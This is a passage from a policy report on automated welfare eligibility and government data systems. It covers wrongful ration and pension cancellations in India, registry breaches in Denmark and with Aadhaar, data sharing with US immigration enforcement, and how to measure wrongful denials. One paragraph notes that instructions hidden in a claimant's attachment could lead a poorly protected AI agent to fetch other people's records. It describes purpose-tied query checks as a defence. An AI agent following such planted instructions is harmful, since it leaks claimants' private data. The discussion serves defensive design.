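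In *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors* (2022), the Supreme Court of India ordered the state to do field checks on every card it had cancelled under directives the central government issued in 2016. Officials also had to consider cardholders' complaints without undue delay. The state's most senior civil servant had to file an affidavit explaining what field checks, if any, had taken place before the cancellations.

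### What the 7.5% measures

By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications for verification and processed 205,734, of which it approved 15,471 (7.5%). The Pulitzer Center concludes that at least 7.5% of the cards were wrongfully rejected, and contrasts this with the state's claim that the system links a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases. The 7.5% figure is good evidence that thousands of eligible families lost their food, but it does not reliably measure how often the software matched records wrongly.

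The applications covered only about a quarter of the cancelled cards. People who knew they were ineligible had little reason to apply, so wrongful cancellations would be more common among applicants than among everyone else. But some eligible families will not have applied because they had moved away, given up or never heard about the order. The 15,471 approvals alone come to 0.8% of the 1.86 million cancellations. If the 7.5% rate held for all the cancellations, about 140,000 households would have lost their cards wrongly. The real number could be even higher, because the field check was fallible. An official who accepted that the car wasn't Bee's but misjudged her income would have recorded the cancellation as correct.

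An approval in 2022 also shows that a family qualified then, but its income could have changed a lot over the previous six years. Not all the errors came from matching, either. The count of cancellations begins in 2014, two years before the state first tried using Samagra Vedika for rations, and Masood's lawyer blamed wrongly entered Aadhaar numbers as well as the algorithm.

The state's 5% figure covers vehicles and houses tagged to the wrong person, so the rate of wrongful cancellations could be much higher or lower. It is also unclear whether "all cases" means all the tags the system made or all the people it checked. If it means people, an error rate just under 5% would be alarming. The state says it has corrected most of these errors, but neither it nor Posidex has published data that would let anyone check.

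In a talk that HuffPost India (2020) reviewed, Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's IT department, said he could produce anyone's digital footprint with about 96% accuracy. In South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024), he said the algorithm filtered out up to 95% of spurious applications, compared with 84% before. That figure doesn't measure how many genuine applicants were refused, since a program that refused everybody would filter out 100% of spurious applications. Ranjan also said the press had found only one genuine applicant whom the system had excluded. Masood replied that thousands had lost benefits.

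Parasa (2024), in a fact-check of a rumour about new cancellations, cites a newspaper report that officials found about 983 cards eligible on verification and restored them, far fewer than 15,471. Parasa also mentions 95,040 cancellations in Medchal district, but doesn't make clear whether the 983 cards belong to that district or to the whole state. If they belong to Medchal, they amount to about 1% of the cards cancelled there.

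Ranjan's main defence is that in-person checks used to depend on officials' discretion, which was "opaque and misused and led to corruption". This is plausible, and there is a case for joining records. India's national auditor, the CAG, criticised Telangana's pension scheme in *Implementation of Aasara Pensions as a DBT Scheme* because the officials who approved applications could not check them against land and vehicle records. Even so, Telangana's ration rules still required physical verification, and Bee says nobody visited her home. Officials could override the system's answer if they gave reasons, but they often sided with the algorithm.

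### Pensioners recorded as dead

Haryana, in northern India, matched its records partly by Aadhaar number, which should have prevented confusion between similar names. Its family database, the Parivar Pehchan Patra, gives each family an eight-digit number and links the family's members to registers of births, deaths, property, tax and government jobs. The state launched the database in 2019 and made it compulsory a year later for anyone claiming welfare.

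Over three years, Haryana stopped the pensions of 277,115 older people and 52,479 widows because its records listed them as dead. Several thousand of them were alive, according to the Pulitzer Center's *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead* (2024). One was Dhuli Chand, who was 102. His family went to the district offices at least ten times, five of them with him, but could not get the entry changed. In September 2022 he put on wedding clothes and rode through Rohtak in a chariot, with a band and a placard saying that he was alive. The state then restored his pension.

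Haryana's chief minister admitted in August 2023 that, of 63,353 people whose old-age pensions the state had halted because of the family database, 44,050 later turned out to be eligible. That is 70%, far worse than Telangana's 7.5%, and in this case the state itself supplied the figure. These pensioners are evidently a different group from the 277,115, and he didn't say how many of the 44,050 had been listed as dead. Other pensioners had lost their payments because the database listed false incomes for them. It listed Daya Kor, a widow, and her nine-year-old granddaughter as each earning 600,000 rupees a year. The chief minister said the government had since corrected most of the records.

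The state has not explained whether these errors came from bad data entry or from the algorithm. An identity number cannot prevent data entry errors. If a clerk mistypes one digit and the result is somebody else's number, the software will find an exact match with the wrong person, and a similarity score will not flag the error. The Tribune reported a later Haryana case in which a man's pension stopped after his wife died. An official blamed his outdated Aadhaar details in the family database.

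A missing match can do the same damage as a false one. In 2023–24, Rajasthan cancelled the payments of about 1.3 million pensioners on the grounds that they had died or moved away. The Pulitzer Center reports that many of them had done neither but had been unable to prove their presence digitally. Where a false match might link a pensioner to someone else's death certificate, Rajasthan was treating the absence of a record as a record of death. Officials said that automated processes had made 95% of the decisions to declare someone dead.

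### Testing the matches before launch

An agency can test matching software on pairs of records that staff have checked by hand. Staff look at documents, telephone or visit to establish whether both records belong to the same person, without knowing what the software decided. The sample should include plenty of pairs that score close to the threshold for a match, since even poor software gets easy pairs right.

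Overall accuracy is not a useful measure of record matching, because almost all possible pairs of records are non-matches. Two databases that each list the same 10,000 people contain 100 million possible pairs, of which only 10,000 are true matches, so software that made no links would be right 99.99% of the time. The agency needs to know what share of the links are wrong and what share of the true links the software missed. It should measure the share of wrong links on the kind of link that will cause people to lose their benefits, such as one between a ration card and a car, because that share rises when few claimants own cars.

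If staff check 1,000 links and find 50 wrong, the true error rate is probably between 3.5% and 6.5%. If only 60 of those links belong to people with a single name, and three are wrong, the rate for that group could be from about 1% to 14%. The agency therefore needs a large enough sample from each group it cares about. It should report errors by language, religion, sex and region, and also by type of name: very common names, initials, single names, names that clerks transliterate in several ways, and surnames that changed on marriage. It should also report a separate figure for people without a recorded date of birth. Nobody can tell from Telangana's single percentages whether the software was accurate for most residents but very inaccurate for men called Syed Ali.

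Checking pairs will not catch every fault, because blocking may have prevented a person's records from being compared, and clustering may have merged them with a stranger's. The agency should also take several hundred households that its staff know well, run their records through the whole system, and compare the finished profiles with the facts. If the supplier won't allow these tests or disclose the threshold, the agency shouldn't sign the contract. An outsider may not be able to run these tests later, as Amnesty International found when it tried to audit the software behind Samagra Vedika.

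The results can then determine two thresholds instead of one. The software links pairs above the upper threshold and keeps pairs below the lower one separate, while a person reviews those in between. The match between Rafiq and the car, which scored 0.82, would go to a clerk, who could see from the house numbers that Rafiq and the car's owner were probably different men.

Even a high-scoring match should only open an enquiry. Chowdhury (2022) reported in *'You Cannot Cancel Before Verification'* that Supreme Court judges told Telangana it could not cancel cards before verifying them. India's Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food & Public Distribution says it has advised states to verify properly, including in the field. Visiting 1.86 million households would be slow and expensive, but many false matches need no visit. If Telangana had sent Bee the car's registration number, she could have disputed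 the match at once, and a clerk could have looked up the owner.

A correct match can also lead to a wrong decision when the record is old. Telangana Today describes a man who had started building a house with state aid when officials found that a vehicle had been registered in his name six years earlier and stopped the payments. An initial check had found that he owned nothing of value. Officials should therefore check whether the person still owns the vehicle, as well as whether they ever did.

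People should be able to see which records the agency has joined to theirs and where each came from, and to reject any that aren't theirs. A false match involves somebody else's data, so the agency should be careful about how much it shows. Bee needed to see the car's registration number, but not Syed Hyder Ali's address or tax file.

A correction also has to reach every copy of the record. Ram Chander and his wife Ompati, both 60, lost their pensions in Haryana in March 2022 because the family database listed them as dead. By July that database showed them as alive, but another one still didn't. Chander went back and forth between the offices until the pensions resumed, about six months after they had stopped. The agency should also keep a record of the rejected link, or the software may make it again the next time it runs. And it shouldn't demand evidence that depends on the faulty record.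 Daya Kor's son needed an income certificate to correct the family database, but the office that issued it asked him for his entry in that database.

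## Limiting what data the system holds and who may use it

Every database that holds a copy of someone's record is another place the record can leak from, and the office running the database may find a new use for it. The risks of breaches and function creep depend on how much data the designers join together, whom they allow to query it, and for what purposes. An agency can reduce both risks by giving each user access to less data.

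### Denmark's population register

Denmark's Central Person Register (CPR) covers about 11 million people, including the dead and those who have moved abroad. Danes use their ten-digit CPR number for healthcare, banking and government services and keep it for life, so a stolen number may still be useful to a thief years later. Private companies can search the register, for instance to find a customer's address. B.T.'s *1039 virksomheder har fået indskærpet sikkerhed efter CPR-læk* (2026) reports that 1,039 organisations had access, including finance companies, telecoms companies, law firms, trade unions and insurers.

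In September 2026, someone used the account of a small IT firm to obtain names, addresses and CPR numbers for about 8.8 million people. The register's notice, *Omfattende uautoriseret adgang til borgeres CPR-oplysninger* (Det Centrale Personregister, 2026), describes this as misuse of a company's lawful right to search. *Data breach at Denmark’s national population register exposes 8.8 million people* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the data protection agency, the intruder ran a very large number of automated searches to find valid numbers. *‘A deeply serious incident’* (Constantin, 2026) puts the total at 14 million lookups in ten days, an average of about 16 a second. If the register had capped a small firm at 5,000 searches a day, the intruder would have reached the limit in about five minutes at that rate.

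Officials discovered the theft only when they came to bill the firm. An employee of the register noticed the unusual activity on 2 October, according to B.T.'s *Misbrug af CPR-adgang stod på i ti dage* (2026). The minister responsible, Christina Egelund, admitted that the safeguards around the firm's access had not been good enough.

An anonymous hacker told the newspaper Politiken that the attack had been easy. According to B.T.'s summary, *It-kriminel hævder at stå bag CPR-angreb* (2026), the hacker claimed to have found a former employee's leaked password, 123456, and written two programs to retrieve the records and store them elsewhere. A security expert who examined the hacker's file for Politiken thought the account was probably true. *Denmark Data Breach Exposes 8.8M People* (Gonzales, 2026) also mentions reports that AI had generated the attack code.

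The register closed the firm's account and informed the police and the data protection agency. The ministry reminded all 1,039 organisations that they must have someone in charge of security and keep checking which employees have access. It also ordered a review of the whole system, due before Christmas 2026, and began to monitor searches. In late November the monitoring stopped a second intruder, who had obtained the details of 11,000 people (Jyllands-Posten, *Endnu et CPR-læk med 11.000 personer er blevet opdaget*, 2026). That is far fewer than the 8.8 million in the first breach, which suggests that monitoring helped, although the second intruder may have wanted fewer records. Neither intruder obtained the names and addresses of people who had asked the register to protect them.

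### Aadhaar logins for 500 rupees

In January 2018 Rachna Khaira, a reporter for the Indian newspaper The Tribune, paid an anonymous seller on WhatsApp 500 rupees and received a login within minutes. With it she could enter any Aadhaar number and see the holder's name, address, photograph, phone number and email address. She paid another 300 rupees for software to print Aadhaar cards. The sellers had approached village computer operators who had lost the work of enrolling people in Aadhaar. The newspaper suspected that more than 100,000 of these operators had bought access over about six months, but this was an estimate, not a count of logins.

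The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, denied that there had been a breach. Its press note called the case misuse of a search tool that officials had been given to resolve complaints (UIDAI, 2018). It said the tool showed no fingerprints or iris scans, and that nobody could misuse names and addresses without them. The Tribune had reported the recent arrest of a man accused of withdrawing money from someone else's bank account with a fake Aadhaar card, which casts doubt on that last claim. Personal details are enough for fraud wherever a clerk accepts a printed card without checking a fingerprint.

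UIDAI also said it logged every use of the tool and could trace offenders. If the sales went on for six months, the logs did not lead anyone to stop them. Denmark had the same problem with its billing records. UIDAI then filed a police complaint naming Khaira, according to The Quint's *Why is UIDAI so confused on whether Aadhaar database was breached*. Prosecuting a reporter who exposes a security hole may discourage others from reporting the holes they find.

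There had been earlier warnings about who could see Aadhaar data. Global Voices' *India's biometric ID system is leaking personal data* (2018) says people on Twitter objected in 2017 to giving state officials database logins. It also cites a ministry report from 2015–16 about a viewer that let government departments see Aadhaar holders' details.

India's national auditor later examined the organisations that use Aadhaar to check people's identity. UIDAI's rules required each one to have its computer systems audited every year. CAG's *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India* includes these figures:

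| Year | Organisations using Aadhaar checks | Audited by a certified auditor | Audited by UIDAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 355 | 121 | 8 |
| 2017–18 | 308 | 110 | 29 |
| 2018–19 | 204 | 106 | 8 |

UIDAI replied that the share of organisations submitting audit reports had risen from about 35% to 52%. But the number of these audits fell, and the share rose because far fewer organisations were using the system.

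The auditor also looked at fingerprint scanners. Until April 2018 organisations could use older devices that did not encrypt the print inside the scanner, so the software connected to them might have kept a copy. UIDAI had demanded audits of that software by March 2017 but received none on time. Over the following year it handled nearly 3.85 billion electronic identity checks. The CAG found that UIDAI could not rule out copying, though it did not find that any had happened. UIDAI answered that the newer devices had removed the risk. That is a fair reply for checks made after April 2018, but it does not help people whose prints an organisation may have stored earlier, since they cannot change their fingerprints.

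From July 2017, organisations also had to keep Aadhaar numbers in a separate secure store. UIDAI did not specify how strong the encryption should be, and it relied on the organisations' own audit reports. The CAG adds that UIDAI had not inspected organisations' equipment before admitting them to the system. In October 2020, UIDAI agreed to the CAG's recommendations, which included auditing every organisation within three years and considering whether to suspend those that missed their annual audits.

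### Estonia's flawed identity cards

Estonia handled a potentially worse problem much better. Its identity cards contain a chip with a secret key, which the holder uses to sign documents and log in to nearly 5,000 public and private services. A matching public key lets others check the signature. On 30 August 2017 an international team of researchers told the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA) about a flaw in the chips, according to the bank LHV's *Important information for ID-card users*. An attacker with enough computing power could work out the secret key from the public one and impersonate the cardholder.

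The flaw affected about 800,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people. The government announced the flaw within a week, before it had a fix. RIA worked with Estonian companies to develop a software update that people could install from home with a card reader, so the state didn't have to replace every card (RIA, *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis*, 2017). On 3 November, after Czech researchers published the details of the flaw, the authorities suspended the electronic functions of 760,000 cards until their holders updated them. The cards remained valid as identity and travel documents.

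By the end of March 2018, people had renewed 494,000 cards, which RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) puts at 95% of those in electronic use. RIA knew of no case in which anyone had exploited the flaw. Because this was a vulnerability and not a breach, Estonia never had to recover stolen data, which is much harder than renewing cards.

Preparation explains much of the result. Estonia had already built remote updating and could suspend a card's functions and later restore them, whereas other countries had to cancel their cards outright. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) also reports that neither the chip's supplier nor the international warning system had alerted the agency, and that many services had no acceptable alternative to the card. An agency that buys an AI model from a supplier is in a similar position.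 Its contract should require the supplier to report flaws promptly, and staff should be able to disconnect the model without closing the service.

### How Aadhaar became hard to avoid

UIDAI had issued 100 million Aadhaar numbers by September 2011 and issued its billionth in 2016. Enrolment was officially voluntary. But welfare agencies stopped offering other ways to claim, which made the number compulsory for anyone who depended on welfare, according to Phenomenal World's *The State and Software Capital* (2025). Supreme Court orders in 2013, 2014 and 2015 affirmed that Aadhaar was voluntary but had little effect on this practice.

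Companies gained access one industry at a time. In 2013, after consulting banks, UIDAI introduced e-KYC, the electronic identity check that ration cardholders now face. The stated aim was to help poor people open bank accounts. Phone companies came next, with a Vodafone pilot in 2015 and a wider launch in 2016. Reliance Jio, a new mobile network, used e-KYC to sign up as many as a million customers a day.

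Parliament passed the Aadhaar Act in 2016. The government had no majority in the upper house, and bypassed it by presenting the act as a money bill, a form normally used for financial matters. The law covered welfare, but it also allowed private companies to use Aadhaar checks for purposes the government approved. Apps were soon running background checks on domestic workers. Public bodies could require the number for school exams and for pensioners' rail discounts.

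Each step had a plausible justification, and an identity check that works for a bank will usually work for a phone company. An organisation could add another use easily, but each addition made it harder for enrolled people to refuse and increased the harm that a failed fingerprint check or a stolen login could do to them.

### The 2018 judgment and the rules that followed

On 26 September 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld most of the Aadhaar Act by four to one. The state could continue to require Aadhaar for welfare benefits and tax numbers, but could not require people to link it to bank accounts or SIM cards. Schools could not demand it for admission. The court also struck down the provision that let private companies use Aadhaar checks under a contract, and reduced the time UIDAI could keep records of identity checks from five years to six months.

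The majority considered the loss of privacy proportionate because the state had promised that nobody would lose a benefit for lack of Aadhaar. The India Forum's *Rights in the Aadhaar Machine* (2025) criticises the judges for accepting that promise and treating evidence of failed fingerprint checks as a dispute over facts. In his dissent, Justice D Y Chandrachud argued that the court should judge the system by its actual effects, particularly on vulnerable people.

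Within a year, Parliament reopened some private use through a 2019 amendment that let banks and phone companies offer Aadhaar as one of several ways for customers to prove their identity. In January 2025 the government issued rules that let other private organisations apply to use Aadhaar checks for services in the public interest. These uses require consent and official approval, so they are narrower than those the 2016 law allowed. But consent means little when the alternative is slow or the clerk doesn't know about it. SFLC.in's *DPI* says people still need Aadhaar in practice to collect rations, open a bank account or enrol a child in school.

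In April 2025 the Supreme Court ordered regulators to allow paper-based alternatives to digital identity checks. The case was brought by people who could not complete the digital checks, including some with facial injuries or visual impairments. The paper option should also help people who prefer not to use Aadhaar, provided that banks and phone companies tell customers it exists.

### Kenya's missing impact assessment

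Kenya tried to build a national identity database, known as Huduma Namba, before it had a data protection law. In 2019 officials registered tens of millions of people. In January 2020 three High Court judges ruled that the government could proceed only under comprehensive regulations. They also barred it from collecting DNA and the GPS coordinates of people's homes, which the law behind the scheme had allowed.

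The government began issuing cards in November 2020. The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group, challenged this because nobody had carried out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of a system's risks to people and how its operators will reduce them. The state replied that it had collected the data before the law requiring assessments came into force. In October 2021 the High Court rejected that argument, quashed the decision to issue the cards and ordered the government to carry out an assessment before issuing them.

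The first ruling limited what data the state could hold, while the second required it to assess the risks before using data it already held. An assessment gives outsiders a document listing the approved uses, against which they can check later ones, though even a court-ordered assessment may be an empty formality. A government would repeat Kenya's mistake with AI if it trained a model on old benefit files and began the assessment after the model was ready.

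### Benefit and tax records in US immigration enforcement

Many immigrants without legal status in the United States pay income tax, so the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has their addresses. In April 2025 the Treasury agreed to provide addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The government relied on an exception in tax law for criminal investigations, because wilfully staying after a final removal order can be a crime. ICE later requested addresses for about 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied roughly 47,000.

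A federal judge in Washington, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, suspended this sharing in November 2025. Under the exception, the requesting agency must already have the taxpayer's name and address and give them to the IRS, so it has to identify a particular person rather than send a long list of names. In February 2026 the judge found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times by answering requests that lacked a proper address. That same month, in a separate case, an appeals court refused to block the agreement itself. The two rulings are compatible because an agreement can be lawful even when officials ignore its conditions. By February 2026 the government had appealed the suspension.

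A similar dispute concerns Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In June 2025 federal health officials gave enrolment data from several states to the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE. They said this would help ensure that benefits went only to people entitled to them. The government also argued that immigration law gives ICE a right to the information. But ICE's stated policy since 2013 had been not to use information from health coverage applications for immigration enforcement.

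A group of states sued, and in August 2025 a federal judge in California, Vince Chhabria, temporarily barred ICE from using their Medicaid data. In December he allowed ICE to receive basic details such as addresses and immigration status, but kept the bar on health records and on data about citizens and lawful permanent residents. The litigation continued into 2026.

People gave these details to pay tax or see a doctor, many after official assurances. Supporters of this sharing can argue that one part of a government shouldn't hide from another the address of someone a court has ordered to leave. But if parents without legal status now avoid Medicaid offices, their children may go without cover even if they are citizens entitled to it. Those children would not appear in any count of rejected applications, because no software would have refused them.

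### What AI adds

Rules on data collection usually list the items an agency may ask for, but a model can infer information that nobody supplied. It might infer from electricity use, changes of address and school records that a couple has separated, which could affect both partners' benefits. An agency should treat such an inference as new personal data, with its own purpose and access rules. It should also label it as an inference wherever it appears, because an estimate of someone's income can otherwise be copied into another database and mistaken for income the person declared.

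An agency may also want to train a model on its case files. A person who sends medical letters with a disability claim expects an official to read them, not that they will be used for training. The model may memorise passages and reproduce them for users who have no right to see the file. Deleting the original letter doesn't remove what the model learned from it, and retraining without it can be expensive. Before training, the agency should therefore decide which files it may use and remove details the model doesn't need.

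Taneja, Stabilito and Illavarasan (2026), in *How the DPG Standard and the Universal DPI Safeguards Framework*, describe an international standard's new requirements for open-source AI systems that seek recognition as "digital public goods". Developers must disclose where their training data came from, how they processed it, and its known biases. The standard covers only products whose developers apply for recognition, so an agency that trains a private model on its own archive does not have to comply.

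AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, can make misuse of a data exchange harder to detect when they have standing access to it. SFLC.in notes that India's AI governance guidelines recommend integrating AI into the country's digital infrastructure. An agent that reviews 20,000 claims overnight might make 100,000 lawful lookups. A monitor that only counts searches could flag this as an attack, or miss a real attack if staff had raised the limit to accommodate the agent. An attacker may not need the agent's password, because instructions hidden in a claimant's attachment could cause a badly protected agent to fetch other people's records.

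### The case for sharing data

Keeping every database separate would harm people too. US schools compare their enrolment lists with food assistance records and give the matching children free meals without an application. This helps children whose parents would never have filled in the form or would have made a mistake on it. A pension office connected to the birth register can write to everyone about to reach pension age. Egelund said after the second Danish intrusion that society benefits greatly from being able to exchange some information fairly easily.

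This is a good argument for particular exchanges, especially when a match gives someone a benefit. A school needs to know only whether a child's household receives food assistance, not the parents' income, immigration status or previous addresses. If the match is wrong, a child may get a free lunch that the rules didn't provide for, which is much less harmful than losing a ration card. The argument is weaker when officials use it to justify a permanent pool of joined records, because the next government can search that pool for other reasons. Telangana's matching system was first used for police profiling and later for welfare, and welfare data can just as easily move to the police.

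### What each control stops

Collecting less data is the only control that works against both thieves and future governments, since neither can take data the agency never had. Kenya's ban on collecting DNA is an example. An agency can often avoid copying records by asking the office that holds them a yes-or-no question. To check someone's age for a pension, it could ask the birth registry whether the person has turned 67. The agency should keep a note of the question, the answer and the date so that it can investigate wrong answers.

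Tying each query to a purpose limits which records a stolen login can reach. The official or AI agent enters a case number, and the exchange checks that the case is open and concerns the person whose record they want. Suppose a benefits office in a country of six million people has 40,000 open cases. Someone who stole all its logins could reach those 40,000 people, less than 1% of the population, instead of everybody. The check would also stop an agent from following a hidden instruction to look up someone with no open case. It wouldn't stop a dishonest official from opening a false case, so the exchange should also limit the number of searches and alert someone to unusual patterns.

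Access logs help catch misuse too small to set off an alarm, such as an official looking up a former partner, but somebody has to read them, as UIDAI's experience shows. Estonia lets people sign in to a state portal and see which institutions have looked at their data in several major registers, so they can notice a search by an office they have never dealt with. Most people will rarely look, so a text message after an unusual search would be more useful. Police may need to hide some searches during an investigation, and an independent body should check those. The log should also record whether an AI agent made the search and on whose behalf.

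Stolen databases are harder to join when each uses a different identifier for the same person. Austria gives each person a separate identifier for each area of government, such as tax or health, and software derives these from a base number that the agencies don't hold. Within a week of The Tribune's report, UIDAI announced a partial version of this, with temporary numbers for people to give out and separate tokens for organisations, though some organisations could continue to store the real Aadhaar numbers. A thief may still be able to match records by name and date of birth, which modern software does well, so an agency should also encrypt the data and keep the decryption keys elsewhere. Encryption protects a copied database, but it would not have helped in Denmark, where the intruder searched through a working account.

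The law can limit function creep by officials by requiring new legal authority for each new use of the data. The agency would have to publish the proposed purpose, the data involved and an impact assessment, and then get parliament's approval. This prevents two departments from quietly agreeing to use people's records for a new purpose. It protects less against a determined majority, as India's 2016 law showed, or against an old exception worded broadly enough to cover a new use. Training a model on case files should count as a new use unless the original law clearly allowed it.

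Deleting data on a set date limits what a later breach can expose. In August 2026 Latvia's road traffic agency confirmed that hackers had taken data on more than 1.2 million people, about two-thirds of the population. *Latvian officials resign after cyberattack exposes data on 1.2 million people* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the data came from payment receipts going back to 2008 and included identity numbers, vehicle registrations and addresses. Accountants may need to keep the amount and date of an old payment, but they rarely need the payer's home address 18 years later. UIDAI had no archiving policy when the CAG examined it. An agency should set a deletion date for each type of data when it begins collecting it, and have software delete the data on that date. The deletion should also cover backups and copies given to AI suppliers.

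## Measuring wrongful denials and setting limits before launch

A system may still deny eligible people even when the agency matches records correctly and protects them well. Every system makes some mistakes, so the agency has to decide before launch how many wrongful denials it would accept and how it will count them.

### Three error rates

A single accuracy figure combines mistakes that harm different people. An agency needs at least these three measures as well.

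| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Share of eligible people denied | eligible claimants denied ÷ all eligible claimants |
| Share of ineligible people paid | ineligible claimants paid ÷ all ineligible claimants |
| Share of flags that are wrong | flags on eligible claimants ÷ all flags |

The share of eligible people who are denied is an honest claimant's chance of being wrongly denied. The share of flags that are wrong matters more to a caseworker deciding how far to trust a flag. Michigan's unemployment agency once used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. Blake reports that a state review of 22,000 fraud findings concluded that 93% involved no fraud. That figure is the share of accusations that were wrong, and the share of honest claimants whom MiDAS accused could be much lower.

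To calculate any of these rates, the agency has to know who was actually eligible. Staff can find out by re-deciding a random sample of claims with full evidence. The sample has to include claims the system passed, because checking only flagged claims wouldn't show how many ineligible claimants the system missed. A sample of decisions also leaves out people who gave up before anyone decided their claim. To find them, the agency needs a household survey, like the research in Jharkhand that measured leakage and exclusion together.

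### A million claims

Suppose an agency receives 1,000,000 claims, of which 20,000 are ineligible. Its system catches 95% of the ineligible claims and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 19,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Eligible | 9,800 | 970,200 | 980,000 |
| Total | 28,800 | 971,200 | 1,000,000 |

The system is right about 98.9% of the claims, yet 9,800 of its 28,800 flags (34%) are wrong. Eligible claims outnumber ineligible ones 49 to 1, so even a 1% error rate among them produces many wrong flags.

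If only 5,000 of the million were ineligible, the same software would produce 4,750 correct flags and 9,950 wrong ones, so 68% of its flags would be wrong. If a supplier tested it on old files, half of them ineligible, only about 1% of the flags would be wrong. An agency should therefore ask what share of the supplier's test cases were ineligible, and recalculate the figure for its own claimants.

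### Why savings are a bad measure

Refusing an eligible person saves as much money as refusing an ineligible one. If each claim in the example is worth $200 a month and the agency refuses everyone flagged, its spending falls by $5.76 million a month. It owes $1.96 million of that to eligible people.

Now suppose an update causes the software to wrongly flag 2% of eligible claims instead of 1%. The monthly saving rises by a third, to $7.72 million, so an official who judged the system by savings would conclude that it had improved.

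Michigan reports the results of MiCARA, its food assistance tool, in dollars. In three months, the tool reviewed 17,500 cases before staff approved them and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, less than $9 a case. A senior official called this "a massive improvement". But Blake notes that the state has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case incorrectly, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $150,000 was actual error.

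A better savings figure would count only the money from claims that staff confirmed as ineligible, minus the cost of the checks. The agency should publish the number of wrongful denials next to it, since even an accurate savings figure leaves out the harm to people who should have been paid.

### When the odds justify a denial

The agency can work out how sure it should be before it refuses a claim. Let p be the probability that the claim is ineligible, c1 the cost of a wrongful denial and c2 the cost of a wrongful payment. If the agency denies the claim, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c1. If it pays, the expected cost is p × c2. Denying is the cheaper choice only when

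(1 − p) × c1 < p × c2

Adding p × c1 to both sides gives c1 < p × (c1 + c2), and therefore

p > c1 ÷ (c1 + c2)

If a wrongful denial is nine times as bad as a wrongful payment, the agency should deny a claim only when the probability that it is ineligible is above 9 ÷ 10, or 0.9. For a claim with an 80% chance of being ineligible, the expected harm is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 from denying it and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from paying it. The agency should pay, even though the claim is probably ineligible.

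In the example of a million claims, a flagged claim has only a 66% chance of being ineligible, well short of 90%. Denying all 28,800 flagged claims would cause 9,800 × 9 = 88,200 units of harm, while paying them all would cause 19,000. If the system automatically denied every claim it flagged, it would do more than four times as much harm as having no system.

Flags become useful when they lead to a check. Suppose a check is always accurate, and the expense of a check and the harm of making the claimant wait total 0.1 units. Checking every flagged claim would come to 2,880 units, far less than paying or denying them all. On these figures, the agency should pay without a check when p is below 10%, and deny without one only when p is above about 99%. Real checks are sometimes wrong, which is another reason to refuse few claims outright.

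This calculation works only if the system's probabilities are accurate. About nine in ten of the claims it scores at 0.9 should be ineligible, which staff can test on the random sample. A probability drawn from other people's cases may also be weak evidence about a particular claimant, and the law may require evidence about that person, as Australia's government conceded over Robodebt. The threshold is therefore best treated as a minimum, and a refusal must also meet the ordinary rules of proof.

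### Who should set the costs

Governments have to make a political choice about how much worse a wrongful denial is than a wrongful payment. Researchers can find out how long refused families go without food and how much of an overpayment the agency usually recovers, but no experiment can show that a denial is nine times as bad. People with the same facts will disagree about how to weigh a family's missed meals against public money. A minister or the legislature should set the ratio in public, where voters and claimants can object to it.

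If officials don't decide how much worse a wrongful denial is than a wrongful payment, whoever configures the software will set that ratio without saying so. If the system denies a claim when the estimated probability that it is ineligible exceeds a threshold t, it treats a wrongful denial as t ÷ (1 − t) times as bad as a wrongful payment. A threshold of 0.5 therefore treats the two mistakes as equally bad. An outsider who knows the threshold can calculate the ratio.

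The cost of a wrongful payment can fall on the recipient as well as on taxpayers. Rachidi (2026), in *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach*, argues that the debate over errors in US food assistance has overlooked the low-income households they affect most. Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026) oppose the policy Rachidi defends, but some of their evidence supports this point. In *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*, they explain that households usually have to repay an overpayment even when it wasn't their fault, and that state agencies caused more than half of the money overpaid in fiscal year 2023. An agency should include this debt in c2. Setting the costs of wrongful payments and wrongful denials equal would still be hard to justify, since a later payment cannot replace the meals a family missed after a wrongful denial.

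Regulation mostly doesn't specify which measures or thresholds to use. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) examined 37 UK and EU documents on how public bodies should check AI. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the organisation that develops it, to set measures and thresholds before testing, but lets the provider choose them. A public authority that puts a system into service under its own name can count as the provider, and would then choose its own thresholds. UK bodies also choose their own. In one UK testing framework, the example threshold is that reviewers judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. If an agency adopted that threshold for a system making a million benefit decisions, the system could pass with almost 200,000 unacceptable decisions.

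### Equal accuracy, different answers

Two versions of a system can have the same accuracy but make their mistakes on different people. Yorke tested this by having GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, sort 1,200 questions put to the British prime minister from 1997 to 2008 into 21 policy topics. Human coders had already labelled the questions. Yorke compared eight reasonable setups. The default gave the model worked examples. Variations included leaving out the examples, asking the model to reason before answering, and telling it the questioner's party.

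Accuracy, meaning agreement with the human coders, ranged from 68.2% to 70.3%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But the label changed with the setup for 24.3% of the questions, and for 17.9% of all questions it was right under some setups and wrong under others. If a benefits system behaved like this, a setting with no significant effect on overall accuracy could determine whether nearly one claimant in five got the right answer.

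Answers also varied between runs of a single unchanged setup, with 5.42% of the questions changing label at least once over five runs. Agreement between setups did not guarantee a correct answer either. On 191 questions, all eight setups agreed on a label that differed from the human coders' choice. The coders may have been wrong about some of these, but the setups all used the same model and so could make the same mistakes.

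Yorke then kept only the questions on which all the setups agreed. The default setup's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no label had changed. A supplier could improve its figures the same way by dropping difficult cases from a test, so an agency should ask how many the supplier excluded and why.

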